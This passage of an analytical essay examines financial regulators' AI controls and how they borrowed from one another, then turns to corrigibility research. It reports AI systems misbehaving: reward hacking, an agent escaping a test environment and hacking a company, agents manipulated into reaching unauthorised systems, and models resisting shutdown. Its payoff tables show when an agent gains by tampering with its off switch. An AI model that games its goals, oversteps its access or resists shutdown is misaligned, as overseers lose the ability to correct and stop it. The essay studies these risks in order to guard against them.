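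SR 11-7 set out duties for boards, which SR 26-2 later left out, and described the roles of model owners and of the staff who control model risk. It called for the inventory to include recently retired models as well as current ones, and for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. It did not describe how to stop a model that was running. The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 in 2017.

The British text, SS1/23, borrows openly from the American SR 11-7. It defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to input data. This is almost word for word the American definition, except that the PRA doesn't require the output to be a number. OSFI defines a model in its own words, but divides it into input, processing and results, much as SR 11-7 did. Like SR 11-7, OSFI also wants recently retired models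 in the inventory. Two regulators could have thought of that separately, but the similar structure makes borrowing more likely.

Regulators could choose the same sound controls independently, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared controls. The closest thing to a shared mistake here is that SR 11-7, SS1/23 and Guideline E-23 all let a bank limit a model's use, but none requires a way to stop it on demand. Copying could explain this omission, but the regulators may also have had the same good reason for it, since all three texts cover the same kind of model, which seldom needs an instant stop.

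### Who wrote the FSB's list?

When the FSB agrees with APRA and the PRA, it shouldn't count as a third independent opinion, because its list is closely tied to the national ones. The reference list in the FSB's June draft includes texts from APRA, MAS, OSFI, the PRA and the US agencies, which account for five of the other six financial texts in the comparison. It also includes guidance from Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Germany, but none of the five texts from outside finance. The entry for the 2026 American guidance links to the 2011 letter. The FSB exists to coordinate national authorities, so it would be expected to draw on their work.

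The regulators also had some people in common. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB's AI workstream, according to a Financial Stability Board press release (2026). MAS was working on its own guidelines at the time and issued the final version eight days before the FSB issued its own. Hong Kong introduced a framework for AI in banking in the same week as the FSB, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

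Bodies that share a leader can still ask for different controls. Michelle Bowman chairs the FSB committee responsible for the workstream and is also the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 less than two months before the committee's draft appeared. The FSB's first practice concerns oversight by the board and senior management, but SR 26-2 does not mention the board's duties.

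In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They come under pressure from others they depend on, imitate organisations that seem successful when they are unsure what to do, and hire people with the same professional training. Regulators are unsure about much of AI, and they meet the same professionals. In 2023 MAS convened banks, trade associations, consultancies and technology companies in Project MindForge to examine AI risks. The FSB draft cites the handbook the group later wrote.

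In *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett asked why different governments adopt the same policies. A policy may spread because experts and admired countries have made it look like the proper thing to do, or because a powerful country or institution pushes for it. Governments may also adopt it to compete for business, or because they have learned from results elsewhere. Of these reasons, only the last suggests that the policy works.

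The case for inventories shows little sign of that kind of learning. The FSB supports its advice by describing the inventory software that some large banks use and saying that it gives them clear visibility of their AI. It doesn't compare failures at banks with and without such inventories. Regulators may still have learned from examiners' experience that never appears in a public document.

One would expect competition to push regulators towards lighter rules. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint letter from two trade associations, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, warns that strict requirements for banks alone could shift business to less regulated companies. The softer American guidance is consistent with this pressure, though the US agencies gave other reasons for it.

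### Did the same incidents prompt them?

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA lists this among the events that raised policymakers' concern. The FSB's final text also includes an example from a life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

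Such events may explain why regulators now say more about agents, but they can't explain the list itself, because the FSB's June draft already contained all twelve practices.

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, almost two years before Knight Capital's router failed, so Knight's losses could not have prompted the rule. The proposal also came before the flash crash of May 2010. A famous failure may give regulators a reason to enforce a rule, or help them defend it, without being the reason they wrote it.

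### Writing down what large firms do

The FSB says it drew on information from financial institutions and their technology suppliers, and it illustrates its advice with examples from real firms. JPMorgan Chase says in its *Response to Consultation* that the FSB also held roundtables. Skadden describes the draft as distilling practices already emerging at leading institutions.

JPMorgan's reply lists its own controls for AI agents. The bank would make each agent's actions traceable, give the agent only the access its task requires, keep the ability to halt, suspend or restrict it, and make a person accountable for it. JPMorgan says these practices broadly align with the FSB's draft. A regulator that asked the bank how to control AI well would hear most of the five controls.

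Other firms' letters overlap, so they add less support than the same number of independent letters would. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers list the same eight practices for agents as JPMorgan, in the same order and nearly the same words. ASIFMA, which objected to parts of Singapore's draft, is one of three members of the Global Financial Markets Association, which also replied to the FSB.

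Large firms disputed parts of the FSB's draft, though, which suggests that it wasn't simply recording what they already do. The draft suggested that a firm could prepare for a supplier's failure by planning to do the work manually. *Response to Consultation*, from the Institute of International Finance, which represents about 400 financial institutions, calls this potentially unrealistic for large-scale automation because firms don't keep enough staff in reserve. The institute's members rely more on being able to switch providers.

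The institute also wanted the FSB to stop using the term "human oversight" for its tenth practice. It argued that automated checks could be enough for low-risk uses, and that the term might lead firms to assign people to pointless checking. The final version keeps the term, according to DIGIT. JPMorgan objected to calling agents "synthetic employees", and the FSB dropped that term.

It is also hard to say who influenced whom. The Federal Reserve now calls model inventories common industry practice, but it had been telling banks to keep them since 2011. When regulators ask large banks about good practice, the banks repeat some of the regulators' own earlier advice.

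### Agreement from outside finance

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, to reduce the risk that autonomous weapons would attack unintended targets. The department had little reason to consult guidance on bank models, but its directive included both senior approval and the ability to halt a system.

Emergency stops come from machinery safety, a separate tradition, and the EU AI Act's "stop" button has more in common with them than with anything in SR 11-7. The Act takes the same general approach to product safety as EU law on machinery and medical devices, so it and the Medical Device Regulation aren't fully independent. The EU's trading rules have a different origin, and require "kill functionality" because automated markets move so fast.

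These traditions all include a way to stop a system and some assessment of what it could harm, whereas banking regulators put the inventory first. Regulators who worked separately therefore agree most on the halt and the scope of impact, while support for the inventory comes more from financial regulators.

US federal agencies also have to keep AI inventories, but their requirements aren't entirely independent of those in finance. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for any industry. It includes some form of all five controls, including a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The FSB draft cites the framework, and the NAIC bulletin names it as one that insurers may rely on. Similar requirements in insurance and banking may therefore come partly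 from NIST.

### How many independent opinions are there?

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. They learn less from interviewing ten members of one family than from interviewing ten strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers. A set of n answers is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers, where r is the correlation between any two answers in the set (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same).

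The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would change across repeated surveys. For n independent answers, each with variance s², this variance is s²/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r because the errors cancel out less, which has the same effect as reducing the number of answers.

| Assumed r | Value of 10 texts | Value of 20 texts | Limit for any number of texts |
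|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation r between regulators' texts is 0.6, ten texts count as about 1.6 independent ones, and another ten add almost nothing. If r is 0.1, the first ten count as about 5.3.

These values of r are assumptions. Nobody has measured the correlation between regulators' texts, and measuring it would be hard because r should describe how far regulators share mistakes. If two regulators agree because they are both right, their agreement isn't evidence of dependence. The formula also assumes that every pair of regulators is equally related, but the PRA and the Department of Defense are clearly less related than some other pairs.

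A better estimate treats the two groups separately. Suppose r is 0.6 among the seven financial texts and 0.1 among the five others, and the two groups are unrelated. The seven then count as 1.5 independent texts and the five as 3.6, for a total of 5.1. If r is instead 0.3 among the five, because two are EU product laws and two come from the US government, they count as 2.3 and the total is 3.8. On either assumption, the smaller group counts for more than the larger one. The rules for one unrelated industry, such as nuclear power or railway signalling, would therefore be a better test of whether the list is right than the rules of five more banking regulators.

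### Can a voluntary list become a rule?

Firms worry that supervisors will start to treat the FSB's menu of practices as a set of requirements. The Institute of International Finance fears that examples such as the FSB's description of dedicated AI inventories could create "de facto supervisory expectations". The Global Financial Markets Association's *GFMA Comment on the Financial Stability Board’s Consultation Report* (2026) raises the same concern about inventories kept with dedicated tools. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers warn against turning the practices into "inflexible, AI-specific checklists", which they say would slow adoption and divert staff from more important risks.

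Their concern is reasonable, because a supervisor with no AI rules of its own may well use a list that other regulators have already endorsed, and an examiner will find it easier to ask why a bank lacks an inventory than to judge whether it needs one. The industry sometimes encourages this borrowing. The American Bankers Association urged US banking agencies to treat the FSB's practices as "a helpful input" to their guidance and supervision. In an earlier letter, *NIST AI Executive Order*, the association had predicted that companies might write NIST's voluntary framework into contracts and that regulators might refer to it.

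Regulators have also extended existing lists to more firms and more models. OSFI's 2017 guideline on model risk applied to banks and other deposit-taking institutions, and the version that takes effect in 2027 also covers insurers. In Britain, the PRA's 2018 principles covered models used in stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe downturn. Its 2023 statement covers banks' models in general.

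Expectations can become weaker too. US agencies stated in 2018 that guidance does not have the force of law, and made that statement a binding rule in 2021. The Federal Reserve now cites the rule in its guidance on models, where it promises not to criticise banks for not following the guidance.

Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has the opposite complaint. It finds the FSB's practices clear and comprehensive but says they lack enforceability and specificity. Because the practices are optional, a firm that does not intend to pay for controls can ignore them.

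A common list helps firms that work across borders. The Global Financial Markets Association says its members already face conflicting requirements within some regions, even over basic definitions. If the card bank operated in four countries that each defined an AI system differently, its staff would have to sort the same software four times. With common definitions and fields, they could keep one record and give each supervisor the relevant part. Skadden suggests that multinationals use the FSB's list as a baseline and add local legal requirements.

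The industry's requests for a common list of controls and for flexibility for each firm are hard to satisfy together. A common list saves a global bank work only if supervisors in each country accept it, and once they do, a bank that departs from it will have to explain why. Regulators could reduce the problem by agreeing on definitions and on what an inventory entry contains, while letting each firm decide how much detail to record for a minor system.

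If regulators went further and agreed on everything, they would all miss the same problems, as lenders that share one scoring model do. Singapore and the United States differ on AI agents, which is inconvenient for a bank that works in both countries, but in a few years regulators will be able to compare the results.

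## What does the list assume about the systems it is meant to control?

Regulators developed most of the five controls for models that take in data and produce an estimate. Each control assumes the system has a particular property, such as effects the firm can trace. The card bank's scoring model has these properties, but an AI agent may have them only in part.

| Control | What has to be true | The scoring model | An agent with tools |
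|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff can count the systems | Yes | Weaker if the agent can create others |
| Named owner | Staff can trace each action to a person | Yes | Weaker if agents give one another tasks |
| Scope of impact | The effects have limits that the firm knows beforehand | Mostly | Weaker if someone adds tools or permissions |
| Senior oversight | Senior people understand the system well enough to set limits | Mostly, through figures such as refusal rates | Weaker, because one result can hide hundreds of steps |
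| Halt | The system stops when someone orders it to | Yes | Usually, but work it has started may continue |

### Where the assumptions weaken

The bank can count its scoring models because buying or building one takes months and produces contracts and test records. Creating an agent doesn't require such records. The Global Financial Markets Association told the FSB that business staff can increasingly set up AI tools themselves, using software that needs little or no programming. A clerk could create an agent in a morning, and if that agent can create others, the number of agents the inventory should list may change several times a day.

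Tracing an action to a person gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. JPMorgan distinguishes agents with their own identity, agents that represent a particular person, and agents with privileged access to a system. Suppose a loan officer asks an assistant to find a missing payslip, the assistant passes the task to a search agent, and the search agent opens the wrong customer's file. The log shows only the search agent's login. JPMorgan suggests keeping records of who authorised an action, within what limits, and how that authority changed as it passed between agents. Those records would let the bank trace the action to the loan officer, even though she asked only for a payslip.

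The scoring model can only produce a wrong number, however badly it fails. The bank can estimate the harm by tracing how that number is used, although the same fault may also affect the supplier's other customers. An agent's effects depend on its tools and objectives, and the FSB warned in its June draft that agents can set or change their own objectives as they interact with their surroundings. If someone connects the letter-writing agent to the payment system in June, a risk rating from March is out of date. The Global Financial Markets Association therefore considers approval before deployment insufficient for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards.

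Senior people can oversee a model without following its mathematics. The association thinks boards should focus on strategy, accountability and how much risk to accept, and leave the approval of individual models to others. That is reasonable for the scoring model, because a director can ask how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Agents are harder to summarise because, according to the FSB's draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them.

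An agent that takes 200 steps to process each card application and gets 99.9% of its steps right would still make at least one mistake in about 18% of applications. If it handled 50 applications a day, a person spending 10 seconds on each step would need about 28 hours to check one day's work. Staff could assess the same applications by hand in 12.5 hours, at 15 minutes each. The FSB suggests that firms may need another AI agent to do the monitoring, but the directors would then have to trust two systems.

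Simple software usually stops when someone tells it to, though it may do a lot of damage first, as Knight Capital's router did. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, say it is easy to program a simple system to shut down when someone presses a button, and expect difficulties only once a system is capable enough to consider ways of avoiding the shutdown.

A firm can design its systems so that many of these assumptions hold. An agent that uses one fixed version of a model to read payslips, has two tools and can't create other agents is not much harder to control than the scoring model. It is also less useful than an agent with more freedom, so the firm has to decide how much control to give up for more usefulness.

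### From "synthetic employees" to a warning

The FSB's June draft advised firms that use more and more agents to adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some appeal because banks have long controlled staff by giving each person an identity, restricting which files they can open and requiring a second signature for large payments, and these controls all work for agents too.

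The Global Financial Markets Association and JPMorgan objected to the comparison in July. They accepted that some controls on agents resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to focus on what the controls achieve, such as tracing an action to its source. CNA reports that in October the FSB replaced the advice with its warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may misread their goals.

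The change matters because many controls on employees rely on how people think. If a manager tells a new clerk to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, the clerk knows that the manager doesn't want him to close them unread and that he could lose his job if he did. An agent might close them unread because that clears the backlog, and it faces no obvious equivalent to the threat of dismissal.

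A manager also learns less from a trial period with an agent than with a clerk. A clerk who was careful during the trial will probably stay careful, but an agent's behavior may change overnight if its supplier replaces the underlying model.

Economists study how a company can use wages and other incentives to get employees with their own interests to act in the company's interest. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that a machine need not have separate interests. It can still do the wrong thing because its designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation in advance, much as a contract can leave some events out. A bonus wouldn't solve that problem, but better instructions and tests might.

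### What is the system trying to do?

Suppose the card bank gives an agent the clerk's task and measures its success by the number of complaints still open. The agent closes 500 complaints without resolving any. The inventory describes the agent correctly, the head of customer service is the agent's named owner, and the agent has used only the files it needs. The directors see a report that the backlog has fallen. Staff could stop the agent within a minute, but nobody sees a reason to.

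The FSB calls this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a system raises its score through a shortcut that doesn't achieve the intended goal. The five controls cover where the bank uses the agent, who answers for it and what it can reach, but not what it is optimizing for. The longer official lists partly fill this gap because they include performance testing, but a test will detect the problem only if it measures whether customers got an answer.

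The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven address this gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted humans to keep control but disagreed about what that meant. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

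Naming an owner partly meets the tracing condition, because an owner who has never learned what the agent can do would satisfy most regulators' wording but fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test. None of the five controls corresponds to tracking. The complaints agent fails the tracking condition because the bank wanted to clear the backlog to help customers, and the agent's behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Giving someone a stop button wouldn't make it do so.

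A system can also track human reasons when nobody is watching it. Adaptive cruise control does so when it slows for a car ahead, and under this account the driver doesn't have to approve each use of the brakes.

The tracking condition is hard to turn into a rule because people have conflicting reasons. The bank wants profitable customers, while applicants want a fair decision. Someone has to decide which reasons count before anyone can test whether the model responds to them. Once that is decided, testing is more practical. Staff could change a fact that should matter, such as an applicant's debts, then one that shouldn't, such as the order of two documents, and see whether each change alters the result.

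### What would an engineer call control?

Control engineers use stricter definitions of "observable" and "controllable", which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. It is controllable if someone can use its inputs to move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

A house has two rooms, and only the first has a thermometer and a machine that can heat or cool it. If the wall between the rooms blocks all heat, nobody can learn or change the temperature of the second room. If heat passes through the wall, an engineer who knows how fast can work out the second room's temperature from the first room's readings and steer both temperatures with the one machine.

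In symbols, let x₁ and x₂ be the room temperatures, measured from the temperature outdoors, and let u be the heat that the machine adds. Over each minute, the temperatures change as follows:

x₁(next) = a·x₁ + k·x₂ + u

x₂(next) = k·x₁ + a·x₂

Here a is the share of its own warmth that a room keeps, and k is the share it receives from the other room. One unit of heat changes the two temperatures by (1, 0) after one minute and by (a, k) after two. An engineer can reach every combination of temperatures only if these two effects point in different directions, which they do whenever k is not zero. The second temperature is also observable when k is not zero.

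The card bank's inventory, logs and tests help it observe its systems, and its permissions and off switch help it control them. An off switch falls well short of controllability because it can move a system into only one state. If the bank stops an agent that has already scheduled a nightly program, the switch doesn't stop the program, and the agent's log may not show it.

The engineering tests require equations for how the system behaves. Nobody has such equations for a large language model and everything it can affect, so a bank can't calculate whether its agents are controllable. It can still ask which parts of their work are hidden from staff and which parts no command can influence.

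### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their game, the machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person has information that the machine lacks.

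Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer chooses wrongly with probability e, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4.

The limit depends on how confident the machine is. If the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. For any p of at least 0.5, deferring beats acting when e is less than 1 − p, which means the person must be wrong less often than the machine would be if it acted alone.

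| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring beats acting if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the switch worked at random, deferring would be no better than the better of those two alternatives, because a random interruption contains no information about what the person wants.

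Their example of a bad overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the child can't judge whether it is driving well, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the general point that a machine has less reason to let a person switch it off when it is too sure of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

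Competent overseers therefore catch more mistakes and give a machine of this kind a stronger reason to defer to them. The bank that gives its reviewers four minutes per file reduces both benefits. A reviewer who approves everything adds no value, because the good and bad actions all go ahead and the average is still 2.

A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time, but an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. The stakes also affect whether the machine should defer. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. Acting is then worth −1 on average, which is worse than switching off, worth 0. Deferring to a person with error rate e is worth 9 − 19e, which is better than switching off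 whenever e is below about 47%. Even a mediocre reviewer is therefore worth having when the machine's mistakes are rare but very harmful.

A firm can use the same arithmetic to decide when an agent should ask for approval, but it shouldn't let the agent decide whether its reviewer is good enough. The game is a design idea, and today's language models don't calculate these payoffs before they act.

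### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Another difficulty is that the person and the machine may have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that gets code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant has information on which one the code suits. Code for the new system crashes a computer that runs the old one.

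In an example with invented payoffs, the code and the computer are each equally likely to be old or new. Matching code is worth 3, new code on an old computer is worth −5, and old code on a new computer is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a user with an old computer refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with a new computer agrees, so the average over all four combinations is 0.75. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average doubles to 1.5. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes not deferring, even though the user is perfectly rational. In this version the assistant could avoid the problem by telling the user which code it has, so explaining a request may matter as much as making one.

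Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty about goals. They imagine a machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, with the details left for it to learn. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The machine would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the details of its mistaken goal.

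Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies does less useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An agent with hundreds of possible actions would therefore lose an especially large amount of useful work if it were made hesitant.

### Can designers build a machine that accepts correction?

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

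They studied a simple case in which an agent earns one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. The second score is hard to choose. Suppose the normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort lowers the value of its normal work to 9.

| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
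|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by interfering with the button when the shutdown score is low, and by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose, when the score is high. It leaves the button alone when the shutdown score is about equal to the score for normal work. This balance is easily upset. If the normal work later becomes worth 13 and the shutdown score stays at 10, interfering is worth 11.8 and leaving the button alone is worth 11.5, so the agent does better by interfering.

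An agent that is completely indifferent to being shut down still has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button or to build one into the agents it creates. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have also shut down, which is a higher standard than most of the regulators' texts set for halting a system.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He considers this an engineering problem to which philosophers can contribute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's first theorem, which doesn't depend on particular scores. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent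 the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

The proof rests on six assumptions. Several are standard in decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more disputable one is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad illustrates a possible solution with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it but drops it when asked, so its general preference differs from its preference after a request. An agent might likewise prefer to finish its task but stop once told to. This is a good way to make the agent obey the button, but it does less to stop the agent from avoiding the request, much as a dog might turn away before its owner sees what it has found.

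In later experiments, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to be neutral about how long they ran, while doing well in a run of any length. Such an agent would have no reason to try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a related condition, under which an agent's preferences about its task and about shutting down don't depend on each other.

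Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as much of this work suggests. A common argument is that almost any agent will try to stay switched on, because that helps with almost any goal. He replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that whether it tries to stay on depends on how it weighs them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can't infer much about how a particular agent will behave from what would happen under most possible goals. Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, although they may not get the ones they intended.

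### Are ordinary controls enough?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the best-known arguments that AI systems can largely be controlled like other technologies. It argues that organisations usually take a long time to adopt powerful technologies and can decide how much to entrust to them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour adapting methods that safety engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They also expect dangerous misunderstandings to show up in minor tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do.

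The failures at Knight Capital and TSB fit this view, since ordinary care could have prevented much of the damage at both. The argument is weaker where good behaviour in small tasks doesn't predict behaviour in large ones. An agent may handle 50 complaints well, then take a shortcut that only becomes available when it gets access to the whole complaints system. APRA also found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were developing governance for it, so some may not wait for the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to collect.

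Others regard the five controls as necessary but not sufficient. The Global Financial Markets Association wants firms to use their existing frameworks where these work, but says that agents also need monitoring while they run. JPMorgan would add checks when an agent acts. For example, before the card bank's agent sent a letter, a separate program would check whether the agent was authorized to write to that customer for that purpose. JPMorgan considers this useful because an agent may not decide what to do until it is running, and because people can't review everything that many agents do together.

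JPMorgan and the association generally argue for flexible rules, so they have little reason to exaggerate the gaps in existing controls. They also say many of the newer practices are still immature. For the agents that banks use now, this middle position is the most convincing of the three. Its supporters only have to show that agents can change or misread a goal after someone has approved the agents, not that agents will resist their owners. The FSB accepts both possibilities in its final text, and PYMNTS quotes the FSB's warning that highly autonomous agents "may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries".

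A more pessimistic view is that the list could give false assurance about very capable systems. Soares and colleagues argue that a system smarter than people might get around limits that looked solid to its designers. They say that restraining a system with the wrong incentives is like fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather remove the incentive to resist. On this view, a successful halt test on today's agent is weak evidence that a much more capable successor could be halted, even if the owner, inventory entry and procedure stay the same.

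In tests, some current models have acted outside set limits or resisted being stopped, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future models would resist when the result would be catastrophic. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. That is a strong reason not to use them on a model that scores card applications. The case for using them is stronger when an agent can move money or change other software, because a mistake about its goals could do much more harm before anyone stopped it.

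The controls can also give false assurance about a system that isn't very capable. Suppose the card bank's directors see that the complaints agent has passed all five controls and so let it pay compensation by itself. They would be relying on evidence about who owns the agent and how to stop it, when they need to know what it is trying to do. Before widening its access, they could have someone telephone 50 of the customers whose complaints it closed.
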